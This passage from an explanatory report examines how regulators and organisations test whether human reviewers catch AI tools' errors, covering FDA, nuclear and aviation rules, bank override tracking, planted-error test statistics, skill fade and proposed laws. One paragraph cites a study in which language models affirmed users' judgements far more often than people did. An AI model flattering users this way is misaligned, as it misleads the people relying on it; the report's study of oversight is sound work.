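2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

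Software that reads scans therefore always counts as a device. Software for urgent decisions does too, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking and blood tests might not need review, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours would. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA now discusses automation bias under the fourth condition.

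The FDA interprets the third condition to mean that software should offer options rather than a single answer. But since January it has chosen not to enforce the rules for software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Critics writing in the National Law Review object that the agency does not explain how it will decide when only one is appropriate. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests a single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results when the alternatives are very unlikely. Goh, Everett and their colleagues tested a similar use and found that doctors with a language model did no better than the model alone.

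Developers can meet the fourth condition by describing the software's data, methods and validation in plain language, and by showing the doctor the relevant facts about the patient. The FDA adds that some developers may need to run usability tests. Developers do not have to show that doctors catch more mistakes when they can review the software's reasoning. Jabbour's experiment, in which explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased AI, suggests that many doctors would not catch more. The FDA requires developers of some image-reading tools to measure how well doctors perform with the tool, but for much other software it accepts the doctor's opportunity to check the reasoning instead.

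### Control rooms and cockpits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews how people run a control room as well as its equipment. The twelve elements of *NUREG-0711, Rev. 2*, an earlier edition of its review manual, include staffing, procedures, training and the monitoring of human performance. The AI Act's conformity assessment does not cover staffing or most training.

One of the last steps is integrated system validation, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) describes as performance-based testing of the whole design. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out the method for the NRC. The plant's designers recruit operators with a realistic range of experience and put them into normal crews, each with a shift supervisor and reactor operators. The crews then run a simulated plant through routine operation, equipment failures and accidents.

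The designers choose the criteria before the tests. Some are pass/fail, such as whether the crew keeps the reactor within its safety limits or completes an emergency action in the time the safety analysis assumes. Other measures, such as workload and how well the crew understands the state of the plant, help explain the results. If a crew fails a pass/fail criterion, the designers have to resolve the problem before they can treat the design as validated. They might change a display or procedure, or train crews differently.

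This test sets a minimum standard, whereas a reader study compares average scores with and without the tool. Nobody could run the plant without a control room, so there is no unaided score to compare with. A minimum standard also means that good work in nine emergencies can't make up for a failure in the tenth.

Simulator tests use few crews. If six crews all handle an emergency correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The tests are good at revealing a confusing alarm that misleads several crews, but they cannot establish that a mistake is rare. The NRC's method therefore also relies on analysis of the design and on a margin of safety.

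CS 25.1302, Europe's rule for the cockpits of large aircraft, requires that qualified, trained pilots can use the equipment to safely perform the tasks it is meant for. As far as practicable, the equipment must also let them manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect of pilots acting in good faith. Manufacturers can rely partly on analysis for familiar designs, but new or complex equipment gets closer scrutiny, often including simulator sessions with pilots. The rule sets no pass mark, and a pilot's mistake during a session does not have to count against the design if the crew can notice it and recover.

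In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them as a team, and includes human factors as well as software reliability.

### Overrides in banks

Loan officers have overridden credit scores for decades, and supervisors once expected banks to study the results. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to examine why staff departed from a model and to track how those decisions turned out. If overrides consistently produced better results than the model, it probably needed to be improved or replaced.

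A bank can fairly easily check the loans it makes despite a low score. If the model predicted that 12 percent of those borrowers would default and only 6 percent do, the loan officers probably knew something that the score didn't reflect. But when staff refuse someone with a good score, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid. It faces the same selective labels problem as a court that jails a defendant.

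US supervisors withdrew the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides. It recommends comparing predictions with outcomes to check the expert judgement built into a model's design, but does not recommend this check for the judgement of the person who uses the model. It excludes generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out chains of actions on their own). Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but they plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

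The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In June 2026, its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposed that financial firms track when staff override AI, analyse the patterns and assess whether the people overseeing AI do so effectively. Firms would investigate staff who approve everything an AI agent recommends, and staff whose overrides suggest that something is badly wrong with the agent. They would also reward staff for the quality of their oversight. But the FSB presents these practices as options for firms, not an international standard, and gives no method or threshold for judging an overseer.

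Officials have meanwhile begun to doubt that people can review every output. In February 2026, firms told the Bank of England that this kind of control was under strain as generative AI and agents moved into core processes, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026). In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that Bank of England and FSB executives considered the review of individual outputs inadequate for generative AI and wanted firms to keep responsibility for the whole process. In June, the Bank's deputy governor said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed.

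This argument is mainly about speed and volume, so it is persuasive for an agent that makes thousands of payments an hour but not for a loan officer who considers ten applications a day. The FSB itself still suggests human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives health-insurance claims as an example. Making a manager responsible for the whole process does not remove the need for measurement, because the manager has to know how often the process gets decisions wrong.

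### What benefits offices, employers and courts could borrow

These tests work best when researchers have cases with known answers, the users are trained and the same task comes up often. Reviewing benefit claims that a program has flagged as fraudulent meets these conditions fairly well. An office could take 200 closed claims, investigate each thoroughly and have an independent panel decide the right answer. Ten caseworkers could then decide every claim twice, once with the program's flag and once without it, several weeks apart. Because the office would know which flags were wrong, it could calculate h and f for each caseworker, which the DWP's fairness assessment could not do.

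A paper file would not capture everything caseworkers can learn, because they can phone an applicant or ask for another document. The Allegheny hotline workers seem to have caught faulty scores partly because they had information from outside the tool. The office could follow the control-room simulator's example and have someone play the applicant, using facts from the investigation.

Hiring is harder to test because an employer can't find out how rejected applicants would have done the job, even by investigating their files. An expert panel could supply reference answers, as panels sometimes do in reader studies. The FDA asks companies to explain how they dealt with disagreement among the experts and to include that uncertainty in the results. Experts might disagree so much about job applicants that the study could show little. They might also share the recruiters' prejudices, and then a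 biased recruiter would score well. A narrower test would avoid this by checking whether recruiters notice plain errors, such as a qualification that the software missed.

Courts are the least suitable setting for testing people and tools together. A test of bail judges could use only past defendants whom a court had released, because no one knows what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem). In sentencing, people disagree about what a correct decision is, as the lenient treatment of young offenders in Virginia showed. A simulated hearing would also remove the pressure of an approaching election, which changed how often real judges followed advice. A simulation could still show whether judges understand a score and notice when one was computed from the wrong criminal record.

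Medical and nuclear regulators also have an easier job because they can predict who will use the product. Radiologists have similar training wherever they work, and a control room has a known staff. A hiring tool might go to a thousand employers, some with professional recruiters and others with a manager who hires once a year. A provider could test a sample of both to estimate how much results might differ between users, but it would not learn from the test that one employer gives its staff 20 seconds per application. This problem is much smaller for a national benefits department that runs its own tool, since it can test its own staff under their usual workload.

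The FDA, the NRC and aviation authorities can also keep a product off the market until the evidence is good enough. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk tools assess their own products, and benefits offices don't need a license to use them. Without the power to block a product, regulators' expectations can disappear quickly, as when US banking supervisors dropped theirs about overrides in a single day. Governments have more control over their own departments. Canada, for instance, could add a test of joint performance to its directive without creating a licensing body.

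The staff time needed for a test depends on how long each decision takes. At the pace of the less specialised clinicians in the knee experiment, reading 200 scans twice, once with AI and once without, takes about 83 minutes. If a benefit claim takes 15 minutes, deciding 200 claims twice takes each caseworker 100 hours, or 1,000 hours for ten caseworkers, not counting the cost of the investigations. The FDA warns that both software and readers can become tuned to a test set, so the office could not reuse the same files indefinitely. The FDA recommends drawing cases from a growing collection, limiting how often each one is used, and recruiting new readers.

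A thousand hours is about seven months' work for one person. That is little staff time for a department that pays 1.4 million advances a year, but a municipality that hires 50 people a year could hardly justify it. Several municipalities that use the same tool could share a test, although each would still have to check whether its own staff work under similar conditions.

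## Methods for testing human oversight

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes ways to test whether an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight rules, ranging from checklists to experiments on the overseers. A municipality that can't afford a full trial could use a checklist instead.

### Checklists and experiments

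An auditor using a checklist looks for things that should exist, such as training records. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions that need overriding. The checklist items below come from Langer and colleagues, and the tests below apply their outline to a caseworker who reviews fraud flags.

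| Requirement in Article 14 | Checklist item | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Stay aware of automation bias | Someone has told the caseworker about the tendency to trust outputs too much | How many wrong flags does the caseworker accept? |
| Understand the tool's limits | The caseworker has had adequate training | Can the caseworker predict which claims the tool gets wrong? |
| Interrupt the tool | There is a stop button | How soon does the caseworker press it in a simulated malfunction? |

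Checklists take little effort to use, but Langer and colleagues point out that they could grow without limit, since an auditor might also ask about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift. A bigger problem is that an office can satisfy every item even if its oversight doesn't work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to review an AI agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the new screen had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An auditor using a checklist would probably still have recorded that the interface supported review.

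Asking staff how well they catch a tool's errors would not help much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any warning. They were often highly confident even when they missed the errors that came without warning. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the error but misread it.

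Experiments avoid this problem but need people trained in psychology or a similar field to run them. The results may not apply to another office, and it is unclear whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. However, a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. An office with full training records and a working stop button would pass easily, so no experiment would follow. It would be safer to choose whether to run an experiment based on how much harm a wrong decision by the office would do. The checklist would still come first, to find offices that don't need an experiment because their staff obviously can't override the tool.

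Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways people can reduce harm: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it so well that the two together do better than either alone. An office could test the first with a simulated breakdown and the second with planted errors. To test the third, it would also need scores for the person alone and the tool alone.

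An organisation can use a template for human oversight to write down who monitors the system, what information they get and when they should step in. The template covers individual outputs, the system's behaviour over time and compliance with the law. Applying it to a hiring process showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. An experiment could have shown that errors were getting through but might not have revealed why.

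### The draft European standard

How much testing providers do under the AI Act will depend partly on the European standard on human oversight, drafted as prEN 18229-3. The contents list of the German standards body's edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In a benefits office, these could mean checking last month's refusals, stepping in when the program flags a claim it can't process, and watching its decisions live on a screen.

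The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The second could be important because, as Laux and Ruschemeier stress, the Act requires providers only to enable awareness. The contents list mentions the test but does not give its method or pass mark. Both clauses and the next topic start on page 21, so the two clauses together take up less than a page, compared with about two pages for the rules on remote biometric identification. A detailed test procedure is therefore unlikely, though the clause could still require providers to run a test of their own design.

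According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft by the British standards body BSI, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft also has a section on measures carried out by deployers, such as an office that buys a finished tool.

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible for the standard, decided to speed up their work on AI by letting drafts skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, a pass mark requested in the enquiry will not appear in the first edition unless the draft already includes it.

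### Forced errors and working conditions

In a guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) suggests that a system have a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs to find out whether people trust the system too much. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and later for training. One of the agency's examples is a tool that proposes how much aid a family should get. In forced error mode, it proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct amount.

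The guide is not binding, and AESIA says only that a system "may" include this mode. The agency doesn't suggest how many errors to plant or how many an official should catch. It asks deployers to analyse how people respond to the wrong outputs but doesn't mention counting the correct outputs they reject, so an official who rejected every output could appear to be an excellent overseer.

The EDPS focuses on the conditions in which people oversee a system. It wants organisations to provide stable contracts, fair pay, healthy hours and enough time for each review. Staff should be able to override the system without fear of the consequences, and after a failure the organisation should look for the causes instead of blaming the operator. Training should include examples of the system's failures, because research has found that this can reduce automation bias. Trainers may also tell staff whether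 to watch more closely for false alarms or for missed cases.

Poland's job centres show why these conditions matter. Staff there almost never changed the category the program assigned. The EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on overrides, and that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. A forced error test in a quiet training room might have found that the same staff were good at spotting wrong categories.

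The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how much staff rely on the system's outputs, and calls for standard metrics for oversight performance. It does not propose specific metrics, so auditors have to decide what to measure.

### A planted-error test

Suppose the benefits office takes 200 closed claims that investigators have established as either fraudulent or honest. The tool correctly flags the 150 fraudulent claims, and the testers make it flag the 50 honest ones too. Caseworkers decide all 200 in random order, with their usual screens and time limits. They clear 30 of the 50 honest claims, so they catch 60 percent of the planted errors. They also clear six of the 150 fraudulent claims, a false override rate of 4 percent.

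The catch rate might have been different with another 50 planted errors. The standard error of the 60 percent rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 6.9 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 74 percent. The caseworkers might normally miss anywhere from about a quarter to just over half of such errors.

The office should set its pass mark before it sees the results. If the mark were 30 of the 50 errors, a team of caseworkers with a true catch rate of 50 percent would pass about 10 percent of the time, and a team with a true rate of 60 percent would fail 44 percent of the time. To protect applicants, the office could instead require the whole confidence interval to be above 60 percent. A team would then need to catch at least 37 errors, and a team with a true rate of 70 percent would fail about two-thirds of the time.

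The office might instead ask whether the caseworkers make the decisions more accurate. If the tool's flags are wrong one time in ten, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false override rate. Here it is 15 times as high, but the confidence interval runs from about 7 to 34, which includes ratios below nine. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false override rate, which rests on only six decisions, so doubling the number of planted errors would barely narrow the interval. If the office instead tested 600 correct flags and the rates stayed the same, the interval would be about 9.5 to 24, and the caseworkers would pass.

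In a test of error detection, adding cases without errors is often more useful than adding cases with them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example using d′, a measure of how well someone tells wrong outputs from right ones. With 100 cases that contain errors and 100 that don't, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. Increasing the number without errors to 400 cuts it to 0.16.

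The test can't show how often the tool is wrong in normal use, because the testers chose the number of errors. To measure that, the office has to investigate a random sample of ordinary flags. The test also needs a realistic mix of errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People may miss different kinds of errors, but a benefits office that planted only wrong numbers would not learn whether its staff notice a missing payslip.

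### What small offices can learn

At 15 minutes a claim, the 200-claim test takes 50 hours of staff time. Ten caseworkers could divide the claims and spend five hours each. This would measure the team's performance, but 20 claims each would be too few to measure any individual's well. For a test of the same length, an employer with two recruiters would have to take each away from other work for 25 hours. If one caught 20 of 25 planted errors and the other caught 10, their joint score of 60 percent would hide individual scores of 80 and 40 percent.

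A small employer might plant only ten errors. If its staff caught six, their true catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 30 to 85 percent, so the test would provide little evidence of whether the oversight was good enough. But if they caught none, their true rate would almost certainly be below 26 percent. A test this small can therefore show that oversight has failed badly, even though it can't confirm that oversight works well.

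Small employers that need a more precise estimate would have to rely on the provider to test people from many customers. The provider could then report how much catch rates varied between customers, and each employer could use a short test to check that its own staff were not far below the others. Without an arrangement like this, a strict testing rule would mainly burden small organisations. Langer and colleagues warn that unclear standards already do this, because small businesses often can't afford a compliance department and may avoid using AI as a result.

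### Alert for the test

People who know that a test contains planted errors will probably look harder than usual, so their score will be closer to the best they can do than to their everyday performance. A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one, because caseworkers who miss most of the tool's wrong flags in such a test are unlikely to do better with a full queue of cases.

The EDPS describes software called Threat Image Projection, which tests security staff during their normal work screening luggage by X-ray. It shows them fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells them whether they caught or missed each one. If staff know that tests happen but not when, they have a reason to stay alert all the time. The extra vigilance also helps with real threats, but it may not last if the tests stop.

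Showing baggage screeners a fictional knife on a screen need not harm anyone if the software reveals the test before staff search the bag. But a false fraud flag on a real applicant could lead to a delayed or denied payment. AESIA restricts forced errors to test environments because they could cause real mistakes in live use. A benefits office could instead put fictional claims in the live queue, much as the DWP mixes in control cases, and withdraw each one as soon as a caseworker has decided it. However, caseworkers couldn't phone a fictional applicant unless someone played the part, and each fictional claim would take time away from real ones.

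Even a well-run test may not predict how people handle the tool's natural errors, which can be subtler than planted ones. To check, the office could investigate a random sample of its recent decisions. In a sample of 200 flags from a tool that is wrong one time in ten, it would find about 20 errors. That is too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, but enough to notice if staff who caught 60 percent of the planted errors had caught almost none of the natural ones. The EDPS cautions that such sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and that people outside the sample may never learn of a mistake in their own case.

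### Skills that fade

A good test result can also go out of date. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. Overseers get less practice at a task when they rarely do it themselves, and they may lose track of what the system is doing if they only approve its outputs. The paper is mainly about AI agents, but much of the research it draws on concerns older kinds of automation.

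The closest evidence about a reviewing task comes from colonoscopy. Gan and Gan cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues of hospitals that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the introduction of AI, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. Loss of skill is a plausible explanation for the drop, but the study does not establish it.

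Testing people only with the tool switched on would miss a loss in their ability to catch errors without it. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that decide how much practice to pay for, given how good their checking tool is. With the weakest tool, staff and tool together caught 86.8 percent of errors, and staff caught 75 percent when the tool first failed. With the strongest tool, they caught 99.3 percent together, but staff caught only 21.5 percent when the tool first failed, because the organisation had stopped paying for practice. These results are simulated, but the mechanism is believable, since practice seems like a waste of money while the tool works.

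Retraining people after a tool fails takes time. Suppose staff lose a tenth of their skill each month, and new training first helps four months after the failure. Gan and Gan calculate that staff must start with about 37 percent more skill than the minimum to stay above it until then.

An office could repeat its planted-error test every year, with and without the tool, but small tests can't reliably detect a gradual decline. With 50 planted errors each time, a fall from 60 to 50 percent in the share caught could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall, the office would need about 385 planted errors in each round.

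Most offices would do better to require practice directly, as some safety regulators do. US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A benefits office could have its caseworkers decide some claims each month without seeing the tool's output, as DWP caseworkers always do.

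The office should also record how much practice people get. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that the regulator could not easily determine how often pilots did so.

### Gaming the score

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, which they call canaries, but acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may game the results. Such gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Counting false overrides stops caseworkers from scoring well by rejecting every flag, but they could still learn to recognise reused test files or warn one another about them. Managers could also choose errors that are easy to spot. An outside body that writes new errors for each test and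 keeps the answers secret would make such gaming harder.

The incentive to cheat also depends on what happens to people who do badly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed canaries should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Staff would have more reason to hide their mistakes if the results affected their pay. An office could give people their own scores privately and report only the team's score, but managers might then not find out about a caseworker who misses nearly all the canaries.

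Pressure to catch every error can also make people work inefficiently. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. A planted-error test can help staff decide which flags need a closer look if the office tells them which kinds of error they missed most often.

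## Proposals to change the law

No law explicitly requires a benefits office to run a planted-error test, and an office whose staff fail one can continue without making changes. Researchers and a UK parliamentary committee have proposed stricter rules. They disagree about who should produce the evidence, and about whether an office whose reviewers catch few errors should improve the review, stop using the tool or let the tool decide alone.

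### Evidence before use

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) proposes a two-stage rule for government agencies. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show that empirical evidence supports any human oversight it plans. Second, the public reviews the justification, and the agency can't adopt the tool without democratic approval. Green also wants monitoring after adoption.

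The rule would reverse the burden of proof. Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and found that they often rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably (cited in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). Under such policies, an agency can adopt a flawed tool, point to the human reviewer as the safeguard, and avoid responsibility for the harm.

A benefits office could get the evidence from a test on closed claims, which would take ten caseworkers about 1,000 hours. It could also run a pilot in which caseworkers see the tool's output only in randomly chosen cases, as the judge did in Dane County. A pilot affects real applicants before anyone has approved the tool, so the rule would need an exception for small trials.

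Public review could settle how much worse it is to refuse an honest applicant than to pay a fraudster, which no test can determine. Managers now usually make this judgement without telling anyone, and the ranking of reviewers A and B depends on it.

The main weakness is that the agency seeking approval also produces the evidence. It could plant errors that are easy to spot, or test staff who know they are being watched. Approval can also go out of date, for instance if the agency upgrades the tool and the reviewers start to add errors instead of removing them. Green's monitoring stage is therefore essential, although it adds to the cost.

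Neither the AI Act nor Canada's directive requires this much. Under the Act, some deployers must describe their oversight measures before they first use a tool, but they don't have to provide evidence that the measures work or get public approval.

*Human oversight done right*, a policy brief written while the AI Act was still a proposal, would extend testing to private companies. It recommends three changes:

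- Article 14 should acknowledge that people often have difficulty judging an algorithm's recommendations.
- Someone should test, for every high-risk application, whether human oversight can prevent harmful outcomes.
- Decision-makers should get feedback on their past decisions so that they can learn from them.

Legislators adopted none of these in full. Article 14 does mention automation bias, but the Commission's first draft of April 2021 already did.

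Testing every high-risk application would be expensive. The Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. Most providers of stand-alone tools also assess their own products, so an authority might see the test results only if it asked for them.

Feedback is more expensive than it sounds, because an office must first find out the right answers. If it investigates 200 random flags a year and the tool is wrong one time in ten, ten caseworkers would each hear about two wrong flags a year, which is too few to learn from. Feedback from appeals costs less, but caseworkers would hear about honest people they refused and never about fraudsters they paid. They would learn more per hour from planted errors, with the answer shown straight afterwards.

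The brief's subtitle recommends using humans to monitor AI "only when effective", which leaves open what should protect people when oversight is ineffective. Under Green's rule, the agency usually could not use the tool. Green makes an exception for decisions that need little discretion, where an agency could rely mainly on a trustworthy tool. The exception might cover checking whether an applicant has reached pension age, but it would not cover deciding whether a parent has neglected a child.

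### Regulating automation bias itself

Under the AI Act, providers only have to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should instead require a reduction in the bias. Providers and deployers would then each have to take measures within their own control that make over-reliance less likely, and an authority could fine them if they did not. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 already requires effective measures, and a breach of it can already lead to a substantial fine. With an explicit rule, an authority would not have to establish this reading of Article 14 before imposing a fine.

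Some proposals draw on American courts, where suggested measures for reducing racial and gender bias include on-screen reminders, a slower pace, simpler tasks, and records that can reveal a pattern over many decisions. These measures may not work well against automation bias, because psychologists regard it mainly as a problem of attention rather than prejudice.

Laux and Ruschemeier also caution that psychologists are still unsure what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI and how it interacts with other biases. A rule against over-reliance might increase algorithm aversion. A better rule would limit all errors that remain after review, including those people introduce by rejecting correct outputs.

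Their more modest proposal is that harmonised standards, the official technical standards that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, should refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. The alternative, a fixed list of measures, could easily contain mistakes. For example, experts relying on intuition might have required reviewers to decide before seeing a tool's output, or required tools to include explanations of their output, but neither measure has reliably helped in experiments.

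However, a provider told to follow "the latest research" could pick whichever study suited it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU's AI Office could help by monitoring the field. If the office published a regular summary of the evidence, providers and authorities would at least start from the same findings. The draft European standard, which has a clause on testing for automation bias, may bring part of the idea to providers.

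A standard test could also make breaches easier to prove, but Laux and Ruschemeier are wary of expecting too much from one. Psychologists still dispute, for example, how well the Implicit Association Test, a widely used measure of unconscious bias, predicts how people behave.

### Performance standards for reviewers

In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) proposes using data-protection law to place the duty on the organisation that makes the decisions. The GDPR holds that organisation responsible for making human intervention meaningful, but sets no standard for its quality. Levitina argues that the organisation should set standards for its reviewers' qualifications, skills and performance, and keep assessing reviewers against them. Under this proposal, the organisation would also include the results in its data protection impact assessment, a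 study of the risks to people whose data it uses.

Levitina also proposes that organisations always tell people about automation, how far a person took part, and how that person worked with the tool. At present, an organisation can decide that a human made the decision and so avoid the special duty to inform people about it. An applicant who was never told about the tool is unlikely to discover that the organisation was wrong. The ICO's hiring inquiry suggests this is a real risk. Universal disclosure would be a small burden and would remove one reason to add a token reviewer.

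Performance reviews could supply the missing figures on how well people decide, but only where the office has cases with known answers. Without such cases, managers would probably measure speed or override rates, which are poor guides to accuracy. Levitina also wants criteria for reviewers' "moral character", which would be hard to apply fairly. An office could more easily check whether its targets reward refusals.

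Data-protection authorities, which can already impose large fines, could enforce these duties. An organisation's data protection officer could monitor compliance, although Levitina concedes that this depends on the officer's competence and understanding of the technology. Levitina also warns of "compliance washing", in which an organisation puts formal compliance ahead of protecting people. Outsiders could check the reviewers' results more easily if the law also required organisations to publish them.

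In draft guidance, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells organisations to train reviewers and record what the reviewers did, but it sets no standard for how good the reviewers' decisions must be.

### Checks around the reviewer

Training and performance reviews are meant to improve individual reviewers. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", which, as Crick describes it, shifts attention to the institution around the reviewer. On this view, competence, information, incentives and organisational capacity determine whether oversight is more than a formality.

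A benefits office could apply this idea by giving a random 5 percent of flagged claims to a second caseworker who doesn't know what the first one decided. Someone outside the office's management would see how often the two disagreed. The rule could also forbid managers from setting targets for refusals. The second reviews would add about 5 percent to review time, and the disagreements would give a minimum error rate.

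The outside recipient matters because managers can contribute to the problem, as they did at some of Poland's job centres. An auditor could easily check that the second decisions took place, but a low rate of disagreement could falsely reassure everyone.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use a tool have with one another, with its developers, and with the people they decide about. On this view, caseworkers develop and maintain expertise through their work with others. A tool that makes its results seem certain may weaken oversight by making professionals less likely to ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 percent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. That finding is about chatbots, so it may not apply to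 a caseworker who sees only a score.

A legislator could turn the practices Banks describes into a legal rule by requiring employers to hold regular discussions of difficult cases and to let reviewers contact the tool's developers directly. Such discussions might have helped participants in the heart-sound experiment, few of whom realised that the AI was failing, to notice sooner, though the experiment did not test this.

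Such meetings would be cheap, and their minutes could reveal faults that no individual file shows. But a legal duty to hold them would be hard to enforce in any useful way, because an inspector can check that a meeting took place but not that a junior caseworker felt able to disagree with a senior one.

### The UK committee's AI Bill

The broadest proposal comes from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members are drawn from both Houses of the UK Parliament. It took evidence from July 2025 and reported on 14 September 2026. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the report makes 20 formal recommendations, and the central one is a dedicated AI Bill.

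The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises the main rules the committee proposes for an AI bill. An AI system that poses a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks, with stricter duties for those whose role or system carries more risk. Organisations would have to disclose when and how they use AI in decisions with significant effects. A single independent regulator would set codes of practice, monitor harm and punish breaches. The committee would also ban some uses of AI.

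The committee also wants stronger data-protection rules on automated decisions, because the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make that person's involvement meaningful. According to Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, the committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer must also be allowed, and able in practice, to act on that view in the time available.

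Independence of this kind is difficult to define, because a tool can improve a reviewer's decisions only by influencing them. A regulator could measure that influence with a comparison like the one in Dane County, where the judge seems to have been fairly independent. But the comparison would not show whether the influence improved the decisions.

Requiring approval before release could produce much stronger evidence. UK regulators currently lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those with unacceptable risks, whereas the FDA can keep an image-reading tool off the market until the company has tested doctors with it. The new regulator would need to ask for similar results, because examining only the tool would not show how well people decide with it. Research published by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) criticises AI policies that require a human to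 make the final decision but examine only the tool's predictions. Washington State's facial recognition law, for example, requires "meaningful human review", which essentially means review by someone with the authority to alter the decision.

The committee believes that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. This is a good reason to hold developers responsible for a faulty model or a confusing screen, but doing so would help less with problems caused by how an office manages its staff.

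Prior approval would also delay useful tools and cost small suppliers proportionately more than large ones. The committee proposes lighter duties for low-risk systems to limit these effects, so the burden would depend heavily on how the law classifies systems by risk.

The government had not accepted any of this by the start of December 2026. Its response was due by 14 November, but Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, complains that none had appeared. In July 2024 ministers promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but Rijo reported in October 2026 that they had still not introduced a dedicated bill.

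### Letting the tool decide

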